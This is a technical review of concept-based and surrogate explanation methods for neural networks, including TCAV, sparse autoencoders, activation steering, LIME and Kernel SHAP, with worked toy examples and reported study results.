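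They also questioned whether networks could be using the concepts that appear in their explanations. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet and infers the room. But a linear model trained on a standard network's activations was often worse at recognising concepts than the explained network was at recognising classes. They measured this by average precision, which is high when a model ranks pictures that contain something above those that don't, and adjusted it for how common each category is. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts such as the colour of a body part and 65.9% for species.

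"Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts one method used to explain it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict, because a network can combine several weak cues into a stronger one. For example, a majority vote of five independent cues that are each right 70% of the time is right about 84% of the time. The results still cast doubt on explanations that rely on one or two concepts the network can barely detect.

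### Scores that change between runs and layers

Even with a single probe dataset, a TCAV score can change when the researcher draws a new sample from it. Suppose a network's logit depends only on plumage, with gradient (1, 0), and a researcher tests the concept "water", whose correct direction is (0, 1). The correct sensitivity is 0, but a CAV estimated from a sample will tilt slightly to one side. If the CAV is roughly (0.01, 1), the sensitivity is 0.01 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 1. If it is roughly (−0.01, 1), the sensitivity is −0.01 and the score is 0. A hundred times as many examples would typically reduce the tilt to 0.001, but chance would still determine whether the score was 0 or 1.

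Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, identify this as a basic flaw in the score. They build on *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), which proved that the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random examples and showed that the variance of the TCAV score need not shrink as examples are added. Scores are least stable for borderline concepts, where people most need a reliable answer.

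The usual remedy is to divide the examples into batches, compute a CAV from each and average the scores. But each batch is smaller, so each CAV is less accurate. Schnoor and colleagues instead compute a single CAV from all the examples and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. Each photograph contributes

Φ(κ S(x) / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the standard error of the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and κ controls how steeply it rises. With κ = 1, a sensitivity of half a standard error contributes 0.69 and one of three standard errors contributes 0.999. Under their assumptions, this number is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A smaller κ reproduces the average score over several batches with less variance.

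They tested both versions on ten attributes and ten species of birds, drawing 250 new samples for each setting. The ordinary TCAV score varied the most, and the version with the smaller κ varied the least. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the main benefit is knowing which scores are uncertain.

Their tests also show that smoothing can't separate an attribute from species. An attribute is more common in some species than in others, so its CAV may partly represent the species. To reduce this effect, the researchers computed a reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. As the number of examples grew, some smoothed scores moved slightly further from this reference because they settled more firmly on a direction that mixed the attribute with species.

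*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) examines how TCAV scores differ between layers. The researchers computed 30 CAVs for "necktie" in networks that distinguish blond hair from other hair. In DenseNet, the average TCAV score for the class "not blond" was 0.99 in one layer, 0.52 and 0.45 in the next two, and 1 in the last hidden layer. Someone who tested only one of these layers could have concluded that neckties mattered a great deal or that they had no significant effect, depending on the layer.

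Part of the explanation is a short proof that also covers the gull network. If only a weighted sum separates a layer from the logit, the gradient and therefore the sensitivity are the same for every input, so the TCAV score must be exactly 0 or 1. In another network, Inception, a layer followed only by averaging and a weighted sum had a mean score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, as 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would give. The average was near one half because the direction had changed sign from one run to the next, not because the concept mattered for half of the photographs.

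Aslam and colleagues recommend computing the CAV as the difference between the average activations of the concept examples and those of the other examples, instead of using a support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier that separates the two groups by the widest gap. The SVM's boundary depends on the few examples closest to it, whereas an average depends on all of them. They also recommend using the last hidden layer as a stand-in for the layers just before it, which saves computation because the proof reduces the score to a single multiplication of two vectors.

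With the difference of averages, the necktie score was 1 in every layer and every run. On ImageNet, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.134 to 0.047 for a ResNet. However, agreement with the last hidden layer got worse in most of the ResNet's tested layers. In one, it fell from 0.93 to 0.66, where 1 means identical scores. Aslam and colleagues recommend keeping the SVM for cases like this.

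They also treat the high necktie score as evidence that the CAV points in the right direction, since more than 99% of the blond people in the collection wear no necktie and the network may have learned this. But few of the people in the necktie examples have blond hair, so the CAV may partly represent hair colour, and the score would then be high even if the network ignored neckties.

A more stable direction can also be less accurate. Suppose there are ten birds, with four gulls on water, one gull on land, four other birds on land and one other bird on water. The average activations are (1, 0.8) for the gulls and (0, 0.2) for the others, so the difference is (1, 0.6). In the network that uses only water, this CAV gives "gull plumage" a positive sensitivity and a TCAV score of 1. The SVM finds the direction (1, 0), because the gull on land and the other bird on water determine where the widest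 gap between the groups is. It correctly gives a score of 0. On real activations, Rane and colleagues found errors with both methods. For their timestamp, which no network had seen in training, the difference of averages gave a steadier result than the SVM, but that result stayed at about 9%.

### Measuring several concepts together

Rane and colleagues attribute these false alarms to analysing one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, taking the other concepts into account. It first finds combinations of activations and combinations of concepts that vary together. For each pair, it ranks the concepts by their weight and credits each one only with the variation that higher-ranked concepts haven't already explained.

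In the ten-bird example, the correlation between plumage and water is 0.6, so plumage on its own accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the variation in the logit of the network that uses only water. Water accounts for all of it, so ICON ranks water first and gives it 100%, which leaves nothing for plumage. (ICON also includes the true label as a variable, which we ignore here.) If the researcher forgot to include water, ICON would give plumage its 36% and report the other 64% as unexplained. The researcher could tell from the large remainder that something was missing, but the 36% would still be wrong.

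Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images for which they knew the importance of each concept. Only 15 of the 100 concepts affected what the networks computed. The error score ranges from 0 (a perfect match with the true values) to 1 (complete disagreement). ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. One of the standard regression methods did slightly better than ICON for the logit.

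In the skin-lesion networks, ICON assigned less than 1% of the importance to artefacts that were absent from the training data. When the researchers trained networks with the microscope artefact in up to 90% of the melanoma images, its share rose to 43%. The shares also varied across layers. Early layers represented the artefact even in the network trained without it, because it was visible in the input images, but later layers filtered it out.

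In the most persuasive test, a network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the participants' sex, while a standard method that tests one concept at a time also linked it to several health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of its earlier improvement over guessing had come from differences related to sex.

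ICON has a low rate of false alarms partly because it is designed to assign all the variation shared by two overlapping concepts to the one with the larger weight. As a result, it may assign too little to a weaker concept that the network does use. If plumage and water always occurred together, the data could not justify any division of the variation between them. ICON also assumes that layers represent concepts linearly. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results by other means, such as testing the network on unusual data. A more direct check is to change the activations along a concept's direction and measure the effect on the output.

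### Concepts that need more than one direction

A layer may distinguish a concept clearly without representing it as a single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The last layer needs straight boundaries between the four animals, but training doesn't require a straight boundary between striped animals and plain ones. If tigers are at (0,0), zebras at (1,1), lions at (1,0) and cows at (0,1), a straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

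They therefore represent a concept as a region. A simple version takes a point's average closeness to the striped examples and subtracts its average closeness to the plain ones. If closeness is e^(−d²), where d is distance, an animal at (0.9, 0.9) has an average closeness of 0.59 to the striped animals and 0.44 to the plain ones. The difference is positive, so the point belongs to the striped region. In practice, they use a classifier with a curved boundary, which needs to store fewer examples.

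A region has no single direction along which to compute a derivative, so they replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the region. They report that these scores agree better with human labels, but that agreement only shows that the region contains the right pictures. In the network that uses only water, every gull has h1 = 1 and falls inside the "gull plumage" region, so the score is 1 for a concept that has no effect on the output. Regions solve the problem of shape, but their scores give less information than a derivative about what the network uses.

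### Building the concepts into the network

A concept bottleneck model doesn't require searching for a direction, because it bases its answer on named concepts it has learned to predict. Crabbé and van der Schaar object that developers must choose and label the concepts before training, which is difficult if nobody knows which ones matter for the task. They also mention concerns about the explanations' reliability. One problem is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something else. Suppose the score for "grey wings" is 0.95 when a grey-winged bird is on water and 0.90 when it is on land. Both look like a confident "yes", but if the final layer gives this score a weight of 20, the difference adds 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the logit, as much as water does in the gull network. Only wings would appear in the explanation. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove this signal,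 but also the model's uncertainty about the concepts.

These models often explain a prediction as a weighted sum of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues show a sum for a bedroom in which a bed adds 4.2, sky adds 1.3, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and 34 smaller terms follow. To test whether people can use such sums, they recruited 125 participants online and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth saw ten example pictures for each class instead.

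Participants in the first three groups marked which concepts were present in a photograph, and software used their answers to update the scores of four possible classes. The participants then chose the class they thought the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the output | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
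| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts present in a photograph that participants marked. For the three concept groups, accuracy is based on the class that scored highest given participants' marks, not on their final choices. The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would have led to the network's answer, so every error came from a concept that a participant missed or marked when it was absent. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well people recognise concepts more than how well they understand the network.

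The advantage of 4.8 percentage points over example pictures is weak evidence of a real difference, because accuracy varied widely between participants (standard deviations of 24 and 30 points) and each group had only about 30 people. The explanations were also sums of concepts rather than TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show how well people understand TCAV.

Participants also chose between explanations of different lengths after seeing how often each matched the network's predictions. Most preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Only 6% preferred 64, which is still fewer than the 112 that a concept bottleneck model for the bird photographs uses.

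## Concept vectors found without labels and tests by intervention

A list of named concepts can leave out the one a network relies on. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, examined how a standard image network recognises basketball and found that the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They then checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. Someone choosing concepts for TCAV would probably have started with the ball and the hoop, and a high score for "ball" would have given them no reason to look further.

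The causes of some mistakes are even harder to guess. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network classified as a shovel. The method traced this classification to the concepts of dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway. Few researchers would have collected pictures of ski pants to explain this mistake.

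Both teams used software to search the network's activations for concepts and named the concepts afterwards, which also avoids the work of labelling pictures. Their methods differ mainly in how they search for directions.

### Clustering and factorisation

ACE, the method that found the jerseys, looks for concepts by clustering. It takes about 50 photographs of one class and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gives about 7,250 segments in total. The small segments can capture textures, and the larger ones can capture parts or whole objects. ACE enlarges each segment to the size of a full photograph, runs it through the network and records the activations in one layer. It then uses k-means to group the segments by these activations and discards those far from the centre of their group. ACE treats the segments left in each group as examples of one concept and computes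 a TCAV score for that concept.

In photographs of police vans, ACE grouped pieces of asphalt together because almost every picture contains a road, but only the police logo, not the asphalt, turned out to be important. ACE discards grass that appears in only one photograph as an outlier, so it can miss a cue that misleads the network only occasionally.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the concepts by pasting examples of each class's four most important ones at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. Random guessing among its 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The collages differ from the network's training images as much as the images in a deletion test do, but they are unlikely to produce the right class by accident. For those 20 classes, the network can evidently classify an image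 correctly even when the parts are not in their usual places.

Clustering puts each segment in exactly one group. Suppose the gull network maps a gull on land to (1,0), an empty stretch of water to (0,1), and a gull on water to (1,1). With two groups, k-means has to put the gull on water with one of the others, although that segment has something in common with both.

Matrix factorisation, which the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes as the other main approach, allows mixtures. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, introduced a method called ICE, which finds the best approximation of the form

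V = SP + U

Each row of V contains the activations at one position of one image. Each row of P is a concept direction, S gives the amount of each concept at each position, and U is the unexplained remainder. No number in S or P may be negative, so concepts can only be added. With the directions (1,0) and (0,1), the gull on water is one unit of the first concept plus one unit of the second, and U is zero.

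If the network computes the logit from the layer using only a weighted sum, each concept has a fixed weight. In the gull network, the weights are 3 for the first direction and 1 for the second, so the logit for the gull on water is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. If the user had asked for only one concept and received (1,0), the remainder U would be (0,1). It would still add 1 to the logit, but the explanation wouldn't show this contribution.

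Zhang and colleagues measured this loss by running the last part of the network on SP instead of V. They compared non-negative factorisation with clustering and with principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the activations vary most and allows negative amounts. Principal component analysis gave the highest fidelity, non-negative factorisation came close, and clustering was worst. With at least 30 concepts, replacing V by SP lowered accuracy by 2–5% for both factorisations. They still preferred the non-negative version because people found its concepts easier to interpret.

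CRAFT applies non-negative factorisation repeatedly to break a concept down into simpler ones. It also maps where each concept appears in a photograph. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), CRAFT requires a layer without negative activations. Any layer that ends with max(0, ·) qualifies, but vision transformers have negative activations, so neither ICE nor CRAFT works for them.

The concepts found may still not be enough to account for the network's answers. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore search for a set of concepts with high completeness, which measures how well the concept scores alone can predict the output. They train a small network to turn the scores back into activations, then divide the resulting accuracy by the original accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both.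 If the original network is right 90% of the time, the version based on concepts 74% and guessing 50%, completeness is (74 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.6. Their importance score, ConceptSHAP, is each concept's Shapley value, calculated with completeness in place of the network's output.

### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering and factorisation typically find between five and fifty concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder looks for thousands at once, for all inputs. It is a small network trained to reproduce the activations of a layer in two steps:

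f = σ(aW₁ + b₁)

â = fW₂ + b₂

Here, a is the list of activations, f is a much longer list of numbers called sparse features, and â is the reconstruction of a. The function σ sets small values to zero. Each row of W₂ is the direction that one sparse feature contributes to the reconstruction, so these rows are the concept vectors. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty λ for every nonzero sparse feature.

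The penalty determines which features the autoencoder uses. Suppose a layer has two activations, the autoencoder has three features with directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), and the penalty is λ for each active feature. The autoencoder can reproduce the point (3,4) as 3 units of the first feature plus 4 of the second, for a penalty of 2λ, or as 5 units of the third, for a penalty of λ. It therefore learns to use the third feature if points in that direction are common.

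This allows a layer to have more concepts than activations, which researchers suspect is normal in large language models. Single activations often respond to several unrelated subjects, probably because the model stores many concepts along directions that are not quite at right angles. But Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the list of sparse features isn't necessarily complete, and they cite work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

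### Giving the directions names

A direction found without labels is a list of numbers, so somebody has to decide what it stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that score highest along it. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to judge ACE's concepts from example images. When one of six images did not belong to the concept, participants identified it 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. When they saw four segments of one concept beside four random segments from the same class, they chose the concept's segments as more meaningful 95.6% of the time.

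Participants agreed less about what the concepts were. On average, 56% of them described a concept with the most common word or one of its synonyms. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The word affects what a user would predict, because a network that responds to faces should behave differently from one that responds to people when somebody turns away from the camera. As with prototypes, even complete agreement wouldn't show that the network responds to what people see.

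Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, treat each channel of a hidden layer as a concept. They found that the images that activate a channel most strongly are not always the ones for which the network uses it most. They therefore illustrate each channel with the images in which it contributed most to the network's output for a particular class, so the same channel can have different examples for different classes.

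In a network that recognised a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the researchers named two channels "red spot" and "black eyes", and they acknowledge that these names rest on their subjective understanding of the examples. The "red spot" channel also contributed at a red stripe in the bird's tail, so "red" may be a better name. Testing the channel on red patches of different shapes could settle which name fits better.

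*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by starting with the names. Its software proposes descriptions for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program marks the places where each description fits. The method drops descriptions that rarely fit. Each concept vector is again a difference of averages, here between the marked segments and segments showing other concepts.

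They check each vector with two average cosines, one with the activations of new segments that show the concept and one with the gradient of the class logit. In the gull network, the plumage vector (1,0) has a cosine of 3/√10, or 0.95, with the gradient (3,1), while the water vector has a cosine of 0.32.

Neither check would detect a concept that is mixed up with another. In the network that uses only water, the faulty plumage vector (1,1)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71 with the gradient and 1 with any gull on water. ConEx reduces this risk by computing activations from the bird's segment alone. But every concept in ConEx has to start as a description, so it can again miss cues that nobody would think to describe.

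### Whether the concepts account for the output

Researchers who propose a new method usually report that it is faithful, but Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that nearly every one of them had used a different measure. Several used deletion tests, which have the same flaws for concepts as for pixels. Kumar and Ahuja propose a more direct test: if the concepts and their importances explain the output, it should be possible to calculate the output from them by simple addition. Their measure, called SURF, predicts the logit for class i as

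ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is the amount of concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is the importance of that concept for the class. The last layer's constant term is added at the end. They argue that the formula should be this simple because it stands for what a user has to do mentally to get from the explanation to the answer.

SURF compares the explanation's predictions with the network's outputs for all classes. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the logits. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, averaged over the images, and is at most 1. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for an image and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the error for that image is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, because the explanation moves 0.2 of the probability from the first class to the third.

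The formula applies only to the last hidden layer, where the logits are weighted sums of the activations, so a perfect explanation exists. For the gull network, it could consist of plumage with importance 3 and water with importance 1, or of a single concept with direction (3,1)/√10 and importance √10. Both give the correct logit for every photograph, but the second mixes plumage with water and would be hard to name. SURF doesn't distinguish between them because it doesn't measure comprehensibility.

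Kumar and Ahuja used such a perfect explanation to test the measures themselves. They took a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 kinds of object, and gave each class one concept copied from the weights of the last layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions as well. A sound measure should report no error for the first explanation and large errors for the other two. These are the probability errors that resulted:

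| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE's | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances that an explanation assigns to concepts, so an explanation with random importances still gets a perfect score. The measure reconstructs the activations from the concept scores and passes them to the network's own last layer. For a gull on water, it recovers the activations (1,1) and computes the correct logit of 3, even if the explanation lists the importance of plumage as 0.5 and that of water as 0.8. Calculating the logit from those importances would give 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3.

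ConceptSHAP's measure also fails, scoring the completely random explanation above the perfect one. It relies on an extra network with about a million parameters, which can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the extra network with a different objective, its agreement with the original network on the random explanation fell from 97.6% to 6.1%.

The check also shows why it isn't enough to count how often an explanation leads to the network's top class. With random importances, SURF's formula still picked that class for 97.5% of the images, although it got most of the probabilities wrong.

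Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven existing methods, with five concepts per class. The last row repeats the completely random explanation for comparison.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | Non-negative factorisation | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | Repeated non-negative factorisation | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
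| ConceptSHAP | Search for completeness | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, from image segments | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Sparse reconstruction | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| Random explanation | None | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

On both error measures, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did about as badly as random numbers. The sparse autoencoder did best but still assigned about a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. It also had the smallest errors with two other image networks, though it picked the same top class for only 62% of the images with one and 72% with the other.

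In a network that predicts attributes of faces, MCD reproduced 96.6% of the network's answers and the sparse autoencoder 81.9%, while three of the other methods did no better than guessing. In a network that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder's predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, a large deviation given that the network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest two causes. Most of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from images of that class, so their scores for other images mean little, but the formula uses those scores to predict every logit. Most methods also don't require the concepts to account for the logits, or require it only of the concepts combined with a remainder that the user never sees. Adding concepts helped MCD and HU-MCD up to a point. For ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP, it brought little improvement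 or made the errors worse.

The results depend partly on how SURF uses the importances. CRAFT's importances come from a sensitivity analysis and were never meant to be multiplied by concept scores and added up. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the weights of the last layer, which suits their formula, so some of the lead of these two methods may come from that choice. CRAFT's concepts may still show correctly which parts of the astronaut photograph led to "shovel". But a user can't work out from the numbers beside "dirt" and "ski pants" how confident the network was, or which class came second.

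### Changing the activations of a language model

SURF doesn't apply to earlier layers, where the effect of a concept on the output isn't a weighted sum. There, researchers can intervene by changing the activations along a concept's direction and observing how the output changes. This is especially convenient in language models, because the effect appears as text that anyone can read.

The simplest direction is the difference of means, w, which is the mean activation on texts with the concept minus the mean on texts without it. To detect the concept in a new text, researchers take the dot product of its activations with w. To steer the model, they replace the activations a with a + αw while the model generates text, where α sets the strength. In the gull network, w for plumage is (1,0) if gulls and other birds are equally often on water. A bird with neither mark, photographed away from water,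 has a logit of −1. Adding w to its activations raises the logit to 2, and the network classifies the bird as a gull.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding such directions in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It tested two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer taken from a public list of automatically labelled sparse features. Each concept had 144 training texts. Another language model wrote 72 that contained the concept, and the other 72 were the Gemma model's ordinary answers.

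The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. To test steering, the researchers added the direction while the model followed everyday instructions. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a fluent text about the Golden Gate Bridge that is irrelevant to the instruction scores 0.

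| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (retraining a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

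The difference of means beat sparse features at both tasks, although it takes far less compute. In the larger model, none of the directions worked nearly as well as a prompt, and stronger steering always made the model follow instructions less well.

The table also shows that a method can detect a concept well but steer the model poorly. The linear classifier is among the best detectors and the worst at steering. Choosing sparse features by their detection score made them much better detectors but slightly worse for steering. The direction that best separates two sets of texts is evidently not the one that most affects the later layers.

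The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. Also, one model wrote the training texts with the concept and another wrote those without it, so a direction may partly represent the difference between their styles. Wu and colleagues also caution that the automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract subjects, which may explain some of the sparse features' poor results.

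Jørgensen and Hansen tested this last point in the larger Gemma model. They labelled sparse features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by subject. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. With these labels, steering by sparse features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA on several forums, but still below prompting.

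This is good evidence that the original labels lowered the sparse features' steering scores, but it doesn't show that a typical sparse feature steers well. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches per forum, out of about 131,000 features, and filtered them by a measure that predicts how well a feature steers. The chosen features steered better than random ones even with their old labels. The LoRA score comes from the original benchmark, which used more awkward labels. Prompting improved with the simpler labels, so LoRA might have too.

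The better score from prompting matters to someone who wants to control the model, but it is not evidence about the model's directions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products. They argue that making the model write about baseball confirms a feature's "baseball" label. The filter that predicted steering ability made little difference, so features matched to tags by correlation alone mostly had the effects their labels implied.

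### What a successful intervention proves

Steering proves that a direction can change the output. This is more than a high detection score proves, but it doesn't follow that the network normally uses the direction. Suppose we add a third activation to the gull network's hidden layer, h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2), and give it a weight of 5:

z = 3h1 + h2 + 5h3 − 1

Since x1 and x2 are never greater than 1, h3 is 0 for every photograph and has never affected an answer. But if a researcher adds 1 to h3, the logit rises by 5 and the network labels every bird a gull. Strong steering can similarly push a language model's activations to values that no ordinary text would produce.

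A successful intervention doesn't confirm that the direction is named correctly either. In the network that uses only water, with logit z = h2 − 0.5, adding the mixed direction (1,1) to a brown bird on land raises the logit from −0.5 to 0.5. The water component causes the entire increase, though plumage could appear to have changed the prediction to gull. This confusion is easier to notice in generated text, because a reader can see what else has changed.

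A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because a network may depend on a concept even if its answer doesn't change. The original gull network depends on plumage, but adding only 0.2 units of plumage to the bird with neither mark raises the logit from −1 to −0.4, so the answer stays "not gull".

Researchers can find out what the network normally uses by removing the concept from ordinary inputs instead of adding it. Setting h3 to 0 changes nothing in the extended network, while setting h1 to 0 for a gull away from water lowers the logit from 2 to −1. In a real network, setting a direction to zero may again produce activations that never occur in practice. Copying the value from another real input is safer because the resulting combination is more likely to occur with real inputs. In this example, copying h1 turns the gull's activations into those of an ordinary brown bird.

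## Surrogate models fitted around one input

Researchers can also experiment on a network without access to its activations, by changing the input and recording the output. A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to the results of many such experiments around one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method for building one, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME works for any classifier because it uses only inputs and outputs.

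### How LIME builds a surrogate

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. It divides a text into words and a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Each part has a binary variable, which is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent. Setting the variable to 0 deletes a word or turns a superpixel grey.

The software creates many variants of the input by switching off parts at random, and runs the network on each one. It gives each variant a weight that falls with its distance D from the original:

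π = exp(−D²/σ²)

The constant σ, called the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls. LIME then looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the network's output for the variant z, z′ is the variant's list of switches, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum, and the penalty is infinite if more than K parts have a nonzero coefficient. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long. LIME therefore chooses them with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks less useful coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

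Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Some of the words LIME identified as most important were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's reliance on headers was not apparent from its high accuracy.

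### The surrogate's coefficients are attribution scores

To explain the gull network's answer at (1,1,0), we can switch the two marks on and off while leaving x3 at 0. This gives four variants, to which we fit a weighted sum with equal weights for all variants:

| White head | Grey wings | Network's logit | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.25 |
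| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.75 |

The surrogate is g = 1.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 1.75. We can measure its fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the network's logits that the surrogate reproduces. The squared errors add up to 4 × 0.75² = 2.25, and the squared differences between the logits and their average add up to 6.75, so R² = 1 − 2.25/6.75 = 0.67.

The coefficients (1.5, 1.5) are the same as the scores that integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the two marks. Each coefficient is the effect of adding one mark, averaged over the cases with and without the other, and the Shapley value for two features is the same average. A linear surrogate fitted around one input is therefore also a feature attribution.

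A different kind of surrogate, a two-step rule, fits better than the weighted sum. It checks for a white head and, if there is one, for grey wings. It gives a logit of 2 if both are present and −1 otherwise, which is right for all four variants. More samples wouldn't remove the weighted sum's error, because the error comes from its form.

### How the weights change the scores

Kernel SHAP, the method of estimating Shapley values by regression, uses the same kind of fit. Lundberg and Lee prove that a weighted sum has exactly the Shapley values as its coefficients if the fit uses all the variants, no complexity penalty and the weights

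π = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) s (M − s)]

where M is the number of features, s is the number switched on, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With ten features, a variant with one or nine of them switched on has a weight of 0.1, and a variant with five has a weight of only 0.0014. The weight is infinite when all or none are on, so the surrogate has to match the network exactly in those two cases.

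For the gull network, this changes the intercept from −1.75 to −1 and leaves the coefficients at 1.5. The surrogate now matches the network exactly for birds with both marks or neither, but it gives a bird with only one mark a logit of 0.5, while the network gives −1. R² over the four variants falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

LIME's exponential weights can also change the coefficients. If the weight halves with each mark switched off, the coefficients rise to 2 for the gull network and fall to 1 for the either-mark network. With a much smaller kernel width, they approach the gradients, 3 and 0. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee had already found that LIME's weights and the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects differently. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weightings also produce coefficients with known interpretations.

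Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this account to eight attribution methods. They prove that each one fits a linear model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in whether the linear model has to match the network's outputs or its slopes:

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
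|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Tiny random changes to the input | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The line from the baseline to the input | Slopes |
| LIME | Features switched off, with exponential weights | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Random choices of a single feature | Outputs |

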